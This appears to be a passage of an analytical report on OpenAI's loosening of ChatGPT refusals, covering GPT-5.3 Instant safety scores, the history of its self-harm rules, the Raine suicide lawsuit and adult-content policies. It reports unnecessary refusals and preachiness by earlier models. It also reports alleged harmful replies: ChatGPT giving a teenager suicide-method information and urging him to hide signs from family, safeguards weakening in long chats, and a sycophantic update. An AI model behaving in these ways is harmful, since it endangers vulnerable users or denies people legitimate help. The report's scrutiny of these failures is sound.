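OpenAI's executives played down the code red. *What OpenAI's 'code red' will accomplish* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described a code red as a standard way for businesses to sharpen their focus. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that there had been earlier ones. Altman planned to end this one after releasing a model in January, so it may have been over by the time GPT-5.3 Instant appeared in March.

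OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI was still struggling to keep subscribers. Refusals are only one possible reason for either problem.

### What OpenAI said it had changed

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), attributes the change to complaints from users that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or answered in a preachy way, particularly on sensitive topics. According to OpenAI, the new model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals" and moralises less before it answers. OpenAI presented this as better judgment, which amounts to a claim that the model had become better at telling harmless requests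 from harmful ones, as in the move from System A to System C.

OpenAI illustrated the change with a request for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant first declined to help anyone hit a real target at long range, because that could make a weapon more effective. It then offered textbook formulas, sample calculations with fictional numbers and help with a game or story. GPT-5.3 Instant's response included questions about the bow, arrow, distance and wind, and a worked example. The model calculated that an arrow leaving the bow at 91 metres per second would fly about 845 metres without air resistance, but realistically only 200 to 350.

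Röttger and colleagues would probably have classed the older reply as a partial refusal. It gave the general physics of archery and withheld the specifics, much as safe-completion training teaches models to do with dangerous dual-use requests. Few people would object to the newer reply, so it is a poor test of the new model's judgment. A model that had become less cautious about everything would have answered the archery question just as readily.

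Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the system card gives a figure for the fall in unnecessary refusals. The announcement does give four figures for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). On questions about subjects such as medicine and law, for example, they fell by 26.8% when the model could search the web and by 19.7% when it could not. For refusals, the announcement provides only the word "significantly" and the archery example.

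Still, the announcement is direct evidence that OpenAI changed how its model refuses because users complained, but not that the complaints were losing it customers. OpenAI may have trained the model on thumbs ratings or side-by-side choices, but "user feedback" could also mean that staff read the complaints and wrote new training examples.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.2 Instant available to paying users until 3 June 2026, so for three months anyone with a subscription could compare its refusals with those of GPT-5.3 Instant by sending both models the same borderline prompts.

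### The safety scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results on Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations representing difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. The score is the share of conversations in which the model's final reply did not break the relevant OpenAI policy, so 1.000 is perfect. The last column of the table below shows the scores for the two newest models as rates of unsafe replies.

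| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Unsafe replies, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.866 | 7.4% to 13.4% |
| Graphic violence or injury | 0.889 | 0.852 | 0.781 | 14.8% to 21.9% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.926 | 3.5% to 7.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.895 | 7.7% to 10.5% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.656 | 0.832 | 0.921 | 16.8% to 7.9% |
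| Hate | 0.959 | 0.851 | 0.868 | 14.9% to 13.2% |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.981 | 2.1% to 1.9% |
| Biology | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% to 0% |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3, the rate of unsafe replies rose by about 80% for sexual content and more than doubled for violent wrongdoing, but fell by more than half for non-violent wrongdoing. OpenAI points out that these rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use because the prompts are deliberately hard.

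The test counts both refusals and harmless partial answers as safe. A model that refused everything would score 1.000 in every row, so the table measures harmful compliance but not over-refusal. If OpenAI had also run the same models on a matching set of borderline but harmless prompts, readers could have seen whether the losses came with a large or small gain in usefulness.

How OpenAI chose the prompts probably doesn't explain the falls. When a developer collects conversations that older models handled badly, some of the failures will have been bad luck, so a new model that is no safer should do a little better on those conversations. Any such effect should have favoured GPT-5.3.

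OpenAI also ran three tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to its replies, with every reply scored, not just the last one. GPT-5.3 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 on mental health (0.985, down from 1.000) and self-harm (0.911, down from 0.920), and higher on emotional reliance (0.992, up from 0.952). It scored higher than GPT-5.1 on all three.

The HealthBench results don't clearly show whether GPT-5.3 Instant, which was trained to give fewer caveats, also leaves out useful ones. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI grades against a checklist written for each. The overall score fell from 55.4% to 54.1%. The new model was 4.0 percentage points better at expressing doubt where nobody could be certain, so it hadn't simply stopped hedging. But it was 10.1 points worse on a measure of when to ask for more information before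 referring someone for care. The PDF of the card describes this as poorer behaviour in emergency triage, while OpenAI's web version leaves out the word "emergency".

### OpenAI's caveats

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.3 got worse on sexual content and self-harm. It adds that the falls in graphic violence and violent wrongdoing "have low statistical significance", meaning that chance could plausibly have produced them. It gives neither the number of conversations nor any margins of error, but a standard formula gives a rough idea of how small the test must have been. If two models score *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* conversations each, then

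*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

and by convention a difference is significant when *z* exceeds about 1.96. For graphic violence, the fall from 0.852 to 0.781 would fail this test only if *n* were below about 230. For self-harm, the much smaller fall from 0.923 to 0.895 would pass only if *n* were above about 800. These are rough figures because the formula treats the two sets of results as independent, whereas both models presumably answered the same prompts. OpenAI may also have used a different threshold.

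If the graphic violence test did have only about 200 conversations, it could easily have missed a real loss of five points, so a non-significant result is weak reassurance. Running more conversations would fix this. Small losses can also add up over several releases even if none is significant on its own. The graphic violence score fell from 0.889 to 0.852 and then to 0.781, and by the same formula that total fall would be significant with as few as 90 conversations.

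OpenAI describes GPT-5.3 as on par with or better than previous launches in all the remaining categories. For hate speech, this is true only compared with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 scored 0.959 and GPT-5.3 scored 0.868, so the rate of unsafe replies roughly tripled over the two releases. A gap that large would be statistically significant unless the test had fewer than about 70 conversations. The whole drop came with GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.3 recovered a little of it, but a reader who skipped the table would not know that hate speech scores had fallen.

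For sexual content, OpenAI has system-level safeguards in ChatGPT, such as filters around the model, meant to catch what the model lets through. These may well block many of the extra violations. Meta tested Llama 3 with and without Llama Guard, but OpenAI does not report scores with its safeguards switched on. It also mentions them only for ChatGPT, although it sold the same model to outside developers through its API. It describes no equivalent safeguards for graphic violence.

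OpenAI's second reassurance is that when it tried the model on live users before the full launch, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. Real conversations are better evidence than a benchmark in one respect, since nobody chose them for their difficulty. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of traffic, and bad replies are a small share of those, so a live test has to be very large to detect an increase of a third. OpenAI does not say how large its test was. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the live test and the benchmark gave different results.

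### Was the model less safe on average?

OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 scores above GPT-5.1 and below GPT-5.2 on average, but GPT-5.3 comes last on the eight tests in the table. Its unweighted average is 0.905, compared with 0.909 for GPT-5.1 and 0.916 for GPT-5.2. With the three simulated-conversation tests included, the averages are 0.921 for GPT-5.3, 0.899 for GPT-5.1 and 0.927 for GPT-5.2, which matches OpenAI's ranking. OpenAI probably averaged all eleven tests, but it doesn't explain its method and may have weighted some more heavily.

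Non-violent wrongdoing has a large effect on any such average. Without it, the mean of the other seven rows falls from 0.945 to 0.928 to 0.902, a steady decline over two releases. An average that gives it more weight can point the other way. Let *w* be the weight on non-violent wrongdoing, with the other seven categories sharing the rest equally:

GPT-5.2 average = 0.832*w* + 0.928(1 − *w*)

GPT-5.3 average = 0.921*w* + 0.902(1 − *w*)

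GPT-5.2 is safer when *w* is below about 22%, and GPT-5.3 is safer when it is above that. Weighting all eight rows equally sets *w* at 12.5%, but there is no particular reason to think equal weights reflect what people ask. Two-thirds of the ChatGPT prompts that Yuan and colleagues used were about illicit activity. If more than a third of those were non-violent, weighting the categories by how often they come up would make GPT-5.3 the safer model.

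Weighting by frequency ignores severity. A hundred replies that help with petty fraud may do less damage than one that helps with an assault. Scores on hard prompts also don't translate directly into harm in everyday use. The individual category scores are more informative than any average of them. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5.3 was worse than its predecessor on sexual content and self-harm, probably worse on the two kinds of violence, and much better on non-violent wrongdoing.

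### Scores for GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI skipped GPT-5.4 in the Instant series, so the next model to compare is GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) is dated 4 May, two months after the GPT-5.3 release. It reports no statistically significant difference between the two models in any category except disallowed sexual content and gore. Gore appears to be the old graphic violence category, which OpenAI renamed, without changing the test, to avoid confusion with requests about violent crime.

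So the test did not detect a recovery in self-harm or violent wrongdoing, though with few conversations it could have missed a small one. After noting the exception for sexual content, OpenAI describes an additional safeguard meant to stop graphic erotica from reaching users. This suggests the model's own score had fallen further, since OpenAI would have little need to explain an extra filter after an improvement. It is less clear whether the score for gore rose or fell. The May results do not end the series, as OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists updates for later models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

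A lower score can also come from a mistake in the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the reasoning model released alongside the Instant line, reports a hate score of 0.868. OpenAI investigated and found that the supposed violations came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. It reports no similar investigation of GPT-5.3 Instant's lower scores, so some of those could be test errors too. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also estimated how often disallowed content would appear in ordinary traffic. A similar estimate for GPT-5.3 Instant would have shown whether its lower scores on hard prompts mattered much in practice.

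### Did the change to refusals cause the losses?

OpenAI set out to make the model less cautious on sensitive topics, and the model then gave more unsafe replies about sex, violence and self-harm. This timing is consistent with the push for fewer refusals having weakened safety. A deliberate policy change is unlikely to explain the sexual content, because an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5.3 Instant did not support adult content, and OpenAI presumably judged all three models in the table by the same policy. The model probably became less reliable at following an unchanged rule on sexual content. This would count as erosion if the model also refused less on that subject, which OpenAI implies but has not shown.

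A higher refusal threshold can't explain the whole table, however. If OpenAI had only made the model slower to refuse, unsafe replies should not have become less common in any category. But the score for non-violent wrongdoing improved by 9 points, after improving by 18 in the previous release. OpenAI must have changed something else too, perhaps by adding safety training on topics such as scams and drugs. That training could have masked a loss from looser refusals in the same category, or looser refusals may have caused no loss there.

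The release also had other aims that could have caused the same falls. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.3 Instant as a stronger writer of immersive fiction. Fiction often includes graphic violence and sex, and a model that writes more vivid scenes might produce disallowed content more often even if it refuses as many requests as before. This could explain why scores fell most in those two categories, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fall in self-harm.

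According to Platformer, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 also made fewer mistaken refusals and that it responded better to prompts about suicide and self-harm. The Instant model's self-harm score rose from 0.874 to 0.923, which is consistent with the second claim, but its hate speech score fell by 11 points. The hate speech score then barely changed with GPT-5.3. OpenAI therefore made similar claims about refusals for both releases, but their scores fell in different categories. This suggests that the details of each training run matter more than the general aim of refusing less, although two releases are very few to judge by.

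OpenAI could narrow down the cause with data it already has. In every 1,000 conversations about sexual content, at least 60 must have gone from a safe reply under GPT-5.2 to an unsafe one under GPT-5.3. If GPT-5.2 refused most of those requests, the change to refusals is the likely cause. If it mostly answered them within the rules, the new model's writing or tone is more likely. OpenAI could publish the number GPT-5.2 refused without revealing any prompts.

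## ChatGPT's rules on suicide and self-harm, 2022 to 2026

GPT-5.3 Instant's self-harm score measures how often one model broke OpenAI's policy, but OpenAI has also rewritten the policy. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, claiming it had loosened its rules on self-harm to keep users engaged. OpenAI has published most of the rules' wording, so anyone can check what changed, but it is much harder to establish why it changed or whether ChatGPT became more dangerous as a result. Self-harm differs from most subjects that chatbots refuse because the person asking is often the person at risk, and a curt refusal could leave them worse off.

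### Three versions of the rule

The oldest public version of these rules is in guidelines dated July 2022, which seem to address the people who prepared ChatGPT's training examples. When a user requested inappropriate content, the assistant was to "provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'", and self-harm was one of seven kinds of inappropriate content. OpenAI published the guidelines in February 2023 with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a post responding to complaints about biased and offensive replies. The page containing the refusal rule also appears in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the October 2025 version of the Raine family's lawsuit.

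OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) replaced the guidelines in May 2024. It separated rules, which users and outside developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI (2025) revised the document the following February and gave each instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a platform-level instruction, but a user can override a user-level one.

| Version | Helping with self-harm | Talking to someone in distress |
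|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | No separate instruction in the passage |
| May 2024 | "Must not encourage or enable self-harm" (rule) | Let users "feel heard and understood", offer crisis resources, and do "not change or quit the conversation" (default) |
| February 2025 | The same ban, word for word (platform level) | Be supportive, suggest further help when appropriate, and "never change or quit the conversation" (user level) |

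The main change came in May 2024, when OpenAI added instructions for talking to people in distress but kept a ban on helping them harm themselves. In this report, this is a policy change, and it counts as erosion only if ChatGPT also became worse at following the ban.

The size of the change depends on how broadly one reads the 2022 text. The family's lawyers say it required ChatGPT to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm". But the passage covers requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and someone who writes that they feel hopeless isn't obviously requesting any of these. A cautious trainer might still have refused, since "depicts" is a broad word. It is also unclear how long the July wording applied, because Fortune (2023) reports that OpenAI updated the guidelines that December.

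The written rules are an uncertain guide to how ChatGPT behaved. In May 2024, OpenAI said it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form, although parts of the Spec came from documents already used in training. GPT-4o launched five days later, so the published draft can't have shaped much of its original training, but an older, unpublished instruction to stay in the conversation might have. In February 2025, OpenAI again said that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

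In the OR-Bench tests, GPT-3.5-turbo began accepting some toxic self-harm prompts with its January 2024 version, four months before the first Model Spec. The tests didn't cover ChatGPT itself, but they suggest that protection could also weaken while the 2022 guidelines were still in place.

### What the Raines allege

Matthew and Maria Raine first sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given their son information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a note, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*. They also accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reported that their lawyers amended the complaint on 22 October to add the claim that OpenAI had relaxed its self-harm rules.

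The amendment changed the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) explains that the lawyers must prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. Jay Edelson, one of the lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

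Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's protections twice. In May 2024, OpenAI told ChatGPT to stay in conversations about self-harm. The lawyers call this contradictory, since ChatGPT had to keep talking about the subject without encouraging it. In February 2025, OpenAI published a list of "disallowed content" that left out self-harm, and put the ban on encouraging it in a section called "Take extra care in risky situations" instead.

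The Model Spec gives only limited support to either point. A model can refuse to describe a method and still keep talking to the user, and OpenAI included an example of this. A user asks for ways to commit suicide, and in the approved reply the model declines, gives the number of a crisis line and offers to keep listening. If the two instructions did conflict, the ban would prevail because it has higher authority.

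Moving the ban to another section also didn't weaken it. That section also bans help with illicit activity, and in one of its examples the model must refuse even to calculate the volume of a bomb for a user who wants to build it. The ban on encouragement is still there in the same words, so *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the amended complaint, is wrong to claim that OpenAI "downgraded" it to an instruction to take care.

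The lawyers' argument is stronger for long conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. A model might correctly mention a crisis line at first and break its rules many messages later. An instruction never to quit would tend to make conversations longer, so more of them would reach the length where the safeguards are least reliable. Harmful compliance could then rise even though the ban and the refusal threshold for any single message had stayed the same.

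Edelson PC supports this with figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% for refusing self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% in tests with several exchanges. The second test seems to have used harder conversations too, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, the perfect score on single prompts was a poor guide to how the model would behave when someone talked to it for hours.

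### Evidence that engagement was the motive

The lawyers infer from the circumstances that engagement was the reason for the rule changes. In their account of the changes, they cite no internal memo or message that gives this reason. OpenAI published the first Model Spec five days before it launched GPT-4o, and the lawyers allege that Sam Altman had brought the launch forward to beat Google and cut months of safety testing to a week. They point to features that they say encouraged emotional dependence, including memory and a humanlike manner, and to a rise in OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. They also allege "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet show from its own knowledge, that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises among users after May 2024.

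Kireyev's results from free research chatbots make it plausible that refusals reduce usage. But a company can know that a rule reduces usage and still change it for another reason.

The lawyers' other evidence is Adam's own use of ChatGPT. *News Alert* gives these figures:

| Month in 2025 | Chats per day | Share with self-harm language |
|---|---|---|
| January | A few dozen | 1.6% |
| March | 200 | 11% |
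| April | 300 | 17% |

The February revision falls between the first two rows, and the lawyers attribute the rise to it. A worsening crisis would also have led Adam to talk more, and more often about self-harm, and the two effects can't be separated using these figures alone. Comparing his usage with that of other distressed users before and after February would help, and OpenAI has the data to do so. The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with Adam in January. If so, that failure began before the revision, while the May 2024 ban applied. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it later withdrew, two weeks after Adam's death.

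Some of the most troubling replies in the complaint would have broken every version of the written rules. In one, ChatGPT allegedly urged Adam not to leave a sign of his intentions where he hoped his family would find it. Edelson PC argues that such replies followed a three-step pattern in the February revision: acknowledge the user's feelings, reassure them and keep them talking. But OpenAI had also told the model to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior" and to encourage people to seek further support, so the replies fit the pattern only if those instructions are ignored.

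The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation tool, a different layer of protection, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing then ended the conversations or alerted his parents. If so, OpenAI had a working detector but had not connected it to an adequate response. A company could fix that without returning to the 2022 rule.

### OpenAI's defence

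OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI said in the filing that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). It also argued that Adam had told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it.

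Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes a passage in which OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. The company told PolitiFact that the family had selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that it had given the court full transcripts under seal. J. Eli Wade-Scott, another of the family's lawyers, called it disingenuous for OpenAI to shift liability.

The figure of 100 referrals and the family's allegations can both be true, because a model can recommend a crisis line in one message and give dangerous information in the next. OpenAI had described roughly this failure in August. The figure also leaves out how many messages called for a referral. One hundred referrals would cover a little over a quarter of the 377 messages that the moderation tool allegedly flagged, though the referrals may have followed other messages. The sealed transcripts would show how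 often ChatGPT referred Adam to help when it should have, and what else it told him.

The case appears to be unresolved. In November 2026 Hindustan Times listed it among the lawsuits facing OpenAI without reporting a verdict. There are now many more of these suits, at least 13 of them over GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' summary of an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report.

Other families have begun to use the Model Spec as evidence. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer. Her parents argue that OpenAI made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gave its guidance on medical advice less authority. The Model Spec supports this argument better on medical advice than on self-harm, where the ban has the highest authority. OpenAI responded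 that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. The company removed GPT-4o from the consumer app in February 2026.

### Free speech and the February 2025 revision

The February revision covered far more than mental health, and OpenAI gave a different reason for it. The company wrote that it believes in "intellectual freedom" and that the assistant should not censor topics in a way that could "shut out some viewpoints from public life". OpenAI told the assistant never to refuse a request unless higher-ranking instructions required it to. The assistant was to assume good intentions when a request was ambiguous, and never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

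In OpenAI's examples, the assistant should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify it, and should explain legal insider trading instead of apologising. OpenAI still barred it from giving detailed steps for making weapons, helping a user who had stated an illegal purpose or writing propaganda for violent extremists.

Press coverage also focused on controversial subjects. An article on TechYes highlighted the move away from "extreme caution" on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and noted that the model would still not encourage self-harm. When OpenAI released the 2022 guidelines, it acknowledged that users had been accusing ChatGPT of political bias since its launch.

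The free speech explanation fits the revision as a whole better than it fits the section on mental health. Worries about censorship don't explain why OpenAI would tell a chatbot to stay in a conversation with someone who is suicidal, and OpenAI had already written that instruction nine months before the February revision. The revision changed "should not" to "should never" and added more detail about tone. Neither this explanation nor the family's accounts well for the section's wording. OpenAI may simply have thought supportive replies were better for people in distress.

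A wish to avoid censorship can also be commercial, since the people who complain about it are customers. In the same document, OpenAI predicted that outside developers who impose "overly restrictive rules" on users "will be less competitive in an open market". OpenAI was writing about other companies' products, but the prediction shows that it believed restrictions could drive users away. The family's lawyers quote a different passage, about maximising users' autonomy, but omit its opening condition, "to the extent it is safe and feasible".

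### When a refusal does harm

The best argument for the 2024 change is that "I can't answer that" is a terrible reply to someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts. It offers no sympathy and no phone number. The person may have told nobody else, and may conclude that mentioning it was a mistake. On a crisis line, by contrast, someone stays on the line and listens. A refusal may also fail to stop the person from looking for dangerous information, since they can rephrase the question or search elsewhere.

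But unlike a crisis counsellor, a chatbot can't judge from someone's voice how urgent the danger is or go and find them. And if its safeguards weaken over a long conversation, it becomes more likely to give a dangerous answer the longer the person talks to it.

Clinicians disagree with OpenAI about how much support a chatbot should offer. In a September 2025 open letter, which Edelson PC quotes, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts with a message beginning "I am not a human and cannot provide the support you need", then direct the user to someone they trust and to a crisis line. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec had marked a very similar reply as a violation. In that reply, the assistant says it isn't a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a crisis number. OpenAI preferred a reply that first acknowledged the user's pain.

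Both sides would have the model withhold information about methods and give a crisis number, and neither recommends the bare refusal of 2022. They differ on whether the chatbot should offer comfort itself or direct the person to human help as quickly as possible. Because the letter is a recommendation rather than a study, it can't show which approach leaves people safer.

According to Digital Trends, OpenAI also worked with 170 mental health professionals in 2025 and more recently with more than 80 licensed experts. They helped design a test of whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. A model that refused every message about suicide would presumably do badly on this test. However, the experts were advising OpenAI on its own product, and they may not all have endorsed its rules.

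A useful safety test for these conversations needs to count both dangerous help and failures to support the person. A refusal rate doesn't measure support, so "I can't answer that" scores as well as a careful reply that declines to describe a method and gives a crisis number. Replacing the bare refusal with the careful reply could even lower the measured refusal rate, though no one would be less safe.

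### Safeguards since the lawsuit

In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can degrade and described the protections it already had. It had trained ChatGPT to decline requests for self-harm instructions, acknowledge the user's feelings and point them to help. Classifiers were supposed to block replies that broke these rules, with stricter settings for minors. OpenAI also wrote there, according to the Los Angeles Times, that its goal was to be helpful, not to hold people's attention.

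OpenAI released new parental controls that autumn. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, parents can't normally read a teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. Edelson PC calls the controls superficial because parents have to find and activate them, and claims that they don't alert parents when a child discusses suicide. OpenAI's description contradicts that last claim, at least for cases its reviewers consider serious.

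In October 2025 OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* (2025) again, changing a general passage about harmful instructions from "refusal or extra caution" to "refusal or safe completion". This matched how OpenAI had trained GPT-5. The lawyers wanted OpenAI to go back to refusing, and they cited Altman's promise that month to relax ChatGPT's restrictions for adults as further evidence of the company's priorities.

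Later reports raise doubts about the alerts to parents. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports on a boy who died in April 2026, months after OpenAI introduced the alerts. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that nobody told them. LBCI's account doesn't establish whether they had set up the controls. According to Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, tests by the child safety group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late, or not at all, to worrying conversations about self-harm, depression and eating disorders.

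### From 86% to 99%

According to Digital Trends, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. In March, GPT-5.3 Instant had scored 91.1% on a test that sounds similar. If the two tests are comparable, OpenAI cut the rate of replies that broke its policies by almost 90% in about seven months.

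A small error rate per reply can still add up over a long conversation. If each reply follows the policy with probability *p*, and failures are independent, then over *n* replies

P(at least one failure) = 1 − *p*ⁿ

| Replies in the conversation | *p* = 0.86 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1% |
| 20 | 95% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Failures probably aren't independent. A model that has failed once is likely to fail again in the same conversation, so the failures would be concentrated in fewer conversations. The simulated conversations may also be harder than most real ones, and some failures will be minor. Even so, 99% is less reassuring for someone who sends 300 messages in a day than for someone who sends three. OpenAI could make the figure more informative by also publishing the share of conversations with at least one serious failure.

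Outside researchers have also found improvements. A study by researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London, cited by Digital Trends, found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These results make it less likely that OpenAI's progress is confined to its own tests. They are weaker evidence about suicide in particular, because Transluce's finding concerns delusions and dependence.

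If the gains are real, OpenAI made ChatGPT considerably safer without restoring the 2022 rule. That counts against the lawyers' view that a flat refusal is the most important safeguard. The gains don't excuse the earlier model's performance, since its 86% score means about one reply in seven broke OpenAI's own policy.

### New limits on violence

In November 2026 OpenAI announced stricter rules on violence. Chip.pl, citing Reuters, reports that ChatGPT will still help people understand the social background of mass attacks or recognise warning signs, but will refuse questions about the weapons attackers used, how they got them and the detailed scale of the harm. If a user keeps returning to violent themes, ChatGPT can end the conversation, and OpenAI can temporarily block the account after repeated incidents.

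The limits are tighter for teenagers. Since early 2026 OpenAI has estimated users' ages from how they write and what they discuss. It moves anyone it believes to be under 18 to a teenage version, which will now give much less practical information about weapons, dangerous materials and security systems. If OpenAI blocks a teenager's account over violent conversations, it plans to tell the parents. It has also promised a report on its safeguards every six months, starting in early 2027.

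ChatGPT will probably refuse more requests from historians and journalists who study attacks, so OpenAI has accepted some loss of helpfulness here. A Chip.pl writer suspects the company mainly wants to protect itself in court. If so, commercial pressure can lead a developer to refuse more as well as less.

The Raines also asked for ChatGPT to end the conversation when a user discusses methods of self-harm, which OpenAI has told it not to do since 2024 in its rules on mental health. There is a reasonable case for treating suicide differently from violence, because a person planning an attack mostly loses help with the attack when the conversation ends, whereas a person thinking of suicide may lose the only place where they had mentioned it. The difference isn't absolute, since in February 2025 OpenAI preferred a sympathetic reply to a flat refusal even when a user wrote that he wanted to shoot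 someone.

A drop in refusals about self-harm therefore doesn't show by itself that ChatGPT became less safe. The documents in the Raine case establish that OpenAI changed how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress but kept the ban on helping them harm themselves. The family's lawyers still have to prove that OpenAI made the change to increase engagement, and that the change led to the replies Adam received. OpenAI's failure to enforce its own ban could explain those replies just as well.

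## Sexual and romantic chat at OpenAI, Meta and xAI

In a post on 14 October 2025, Sam Altman promised to relax ChatGPT's restrictions and to allow erotica for adults. The Raine family's lawyers cited the first promise. Many people want sexual or romantic conversations with chatbots, so a developer can gain users by allowing them. OpenAI planned to allow more of this content, Meta's internal rules already allowed some of it, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, built products around it.

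Letting adults read erotica is a policy change that people can reasonably disagree about. Flirting with a child or making a sexual image of a real person without their consent is a failure to protect that person, whatever the rules for adults say. But looser rules for adults can make such failures more likely, because the system then has to distinguish adults from children and real people from fictional ones.

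### Grading the evidence about motive

All three companies stood to gain from allowing this content, but that doesn't prove that they changed their rules for commercial reasons. The evidence about motive falls into four grades, from strongest to weakest:

- an internal document, written before anyone had to defend the decision in public
- named testimony from someone in a position to know
- unnamed sources, whose position and grudges readers can't assess
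- inference from timing, such as a rule that changed when the company was short of users.

The order is only a rough guide. An internal document may record a rule without explaining it, and several unnamed employees who agree may be more convincing than one named person with a grievance. A claim in a lawsuit is only as good as the evidence the lawyers cite. An outside expert's opinion about a company's motives is an inference, even when the expert is named.

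### OpenAI's plan for an adult mode

Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*. MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that OpenAI could safely relax most of the restrictions because it had since reduced the serious risks and had new tools. OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults in December, as it expanded its use of age checks.

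The post by Altman, who heads OpenAI, shows that users' dissatisfaction was one reason for the change, but not that OpenAI was losing money over the restrictions. Altman also denied one commercial motive, though he was talking about the chatbot's personality, not about erotica. The Daily Dot quotes him as saying that ChatGPT should act like a friend only if the user wanted that, "not because we are usage-maxxing".

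The timing suggests a commercial motive. OpenAI was then trying to raise ChatGPT's daily users by the end of the year, and the erotica was due in December. O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*, quotes an outside specialist who thought ChatGPT's subscriptions weren't earning much and that erotica would bring in "quick money". The argument from timing and the specialist's view are both inferences, and a planning document that forecast how many subscribers the feature would attract would be much stronger evidence.

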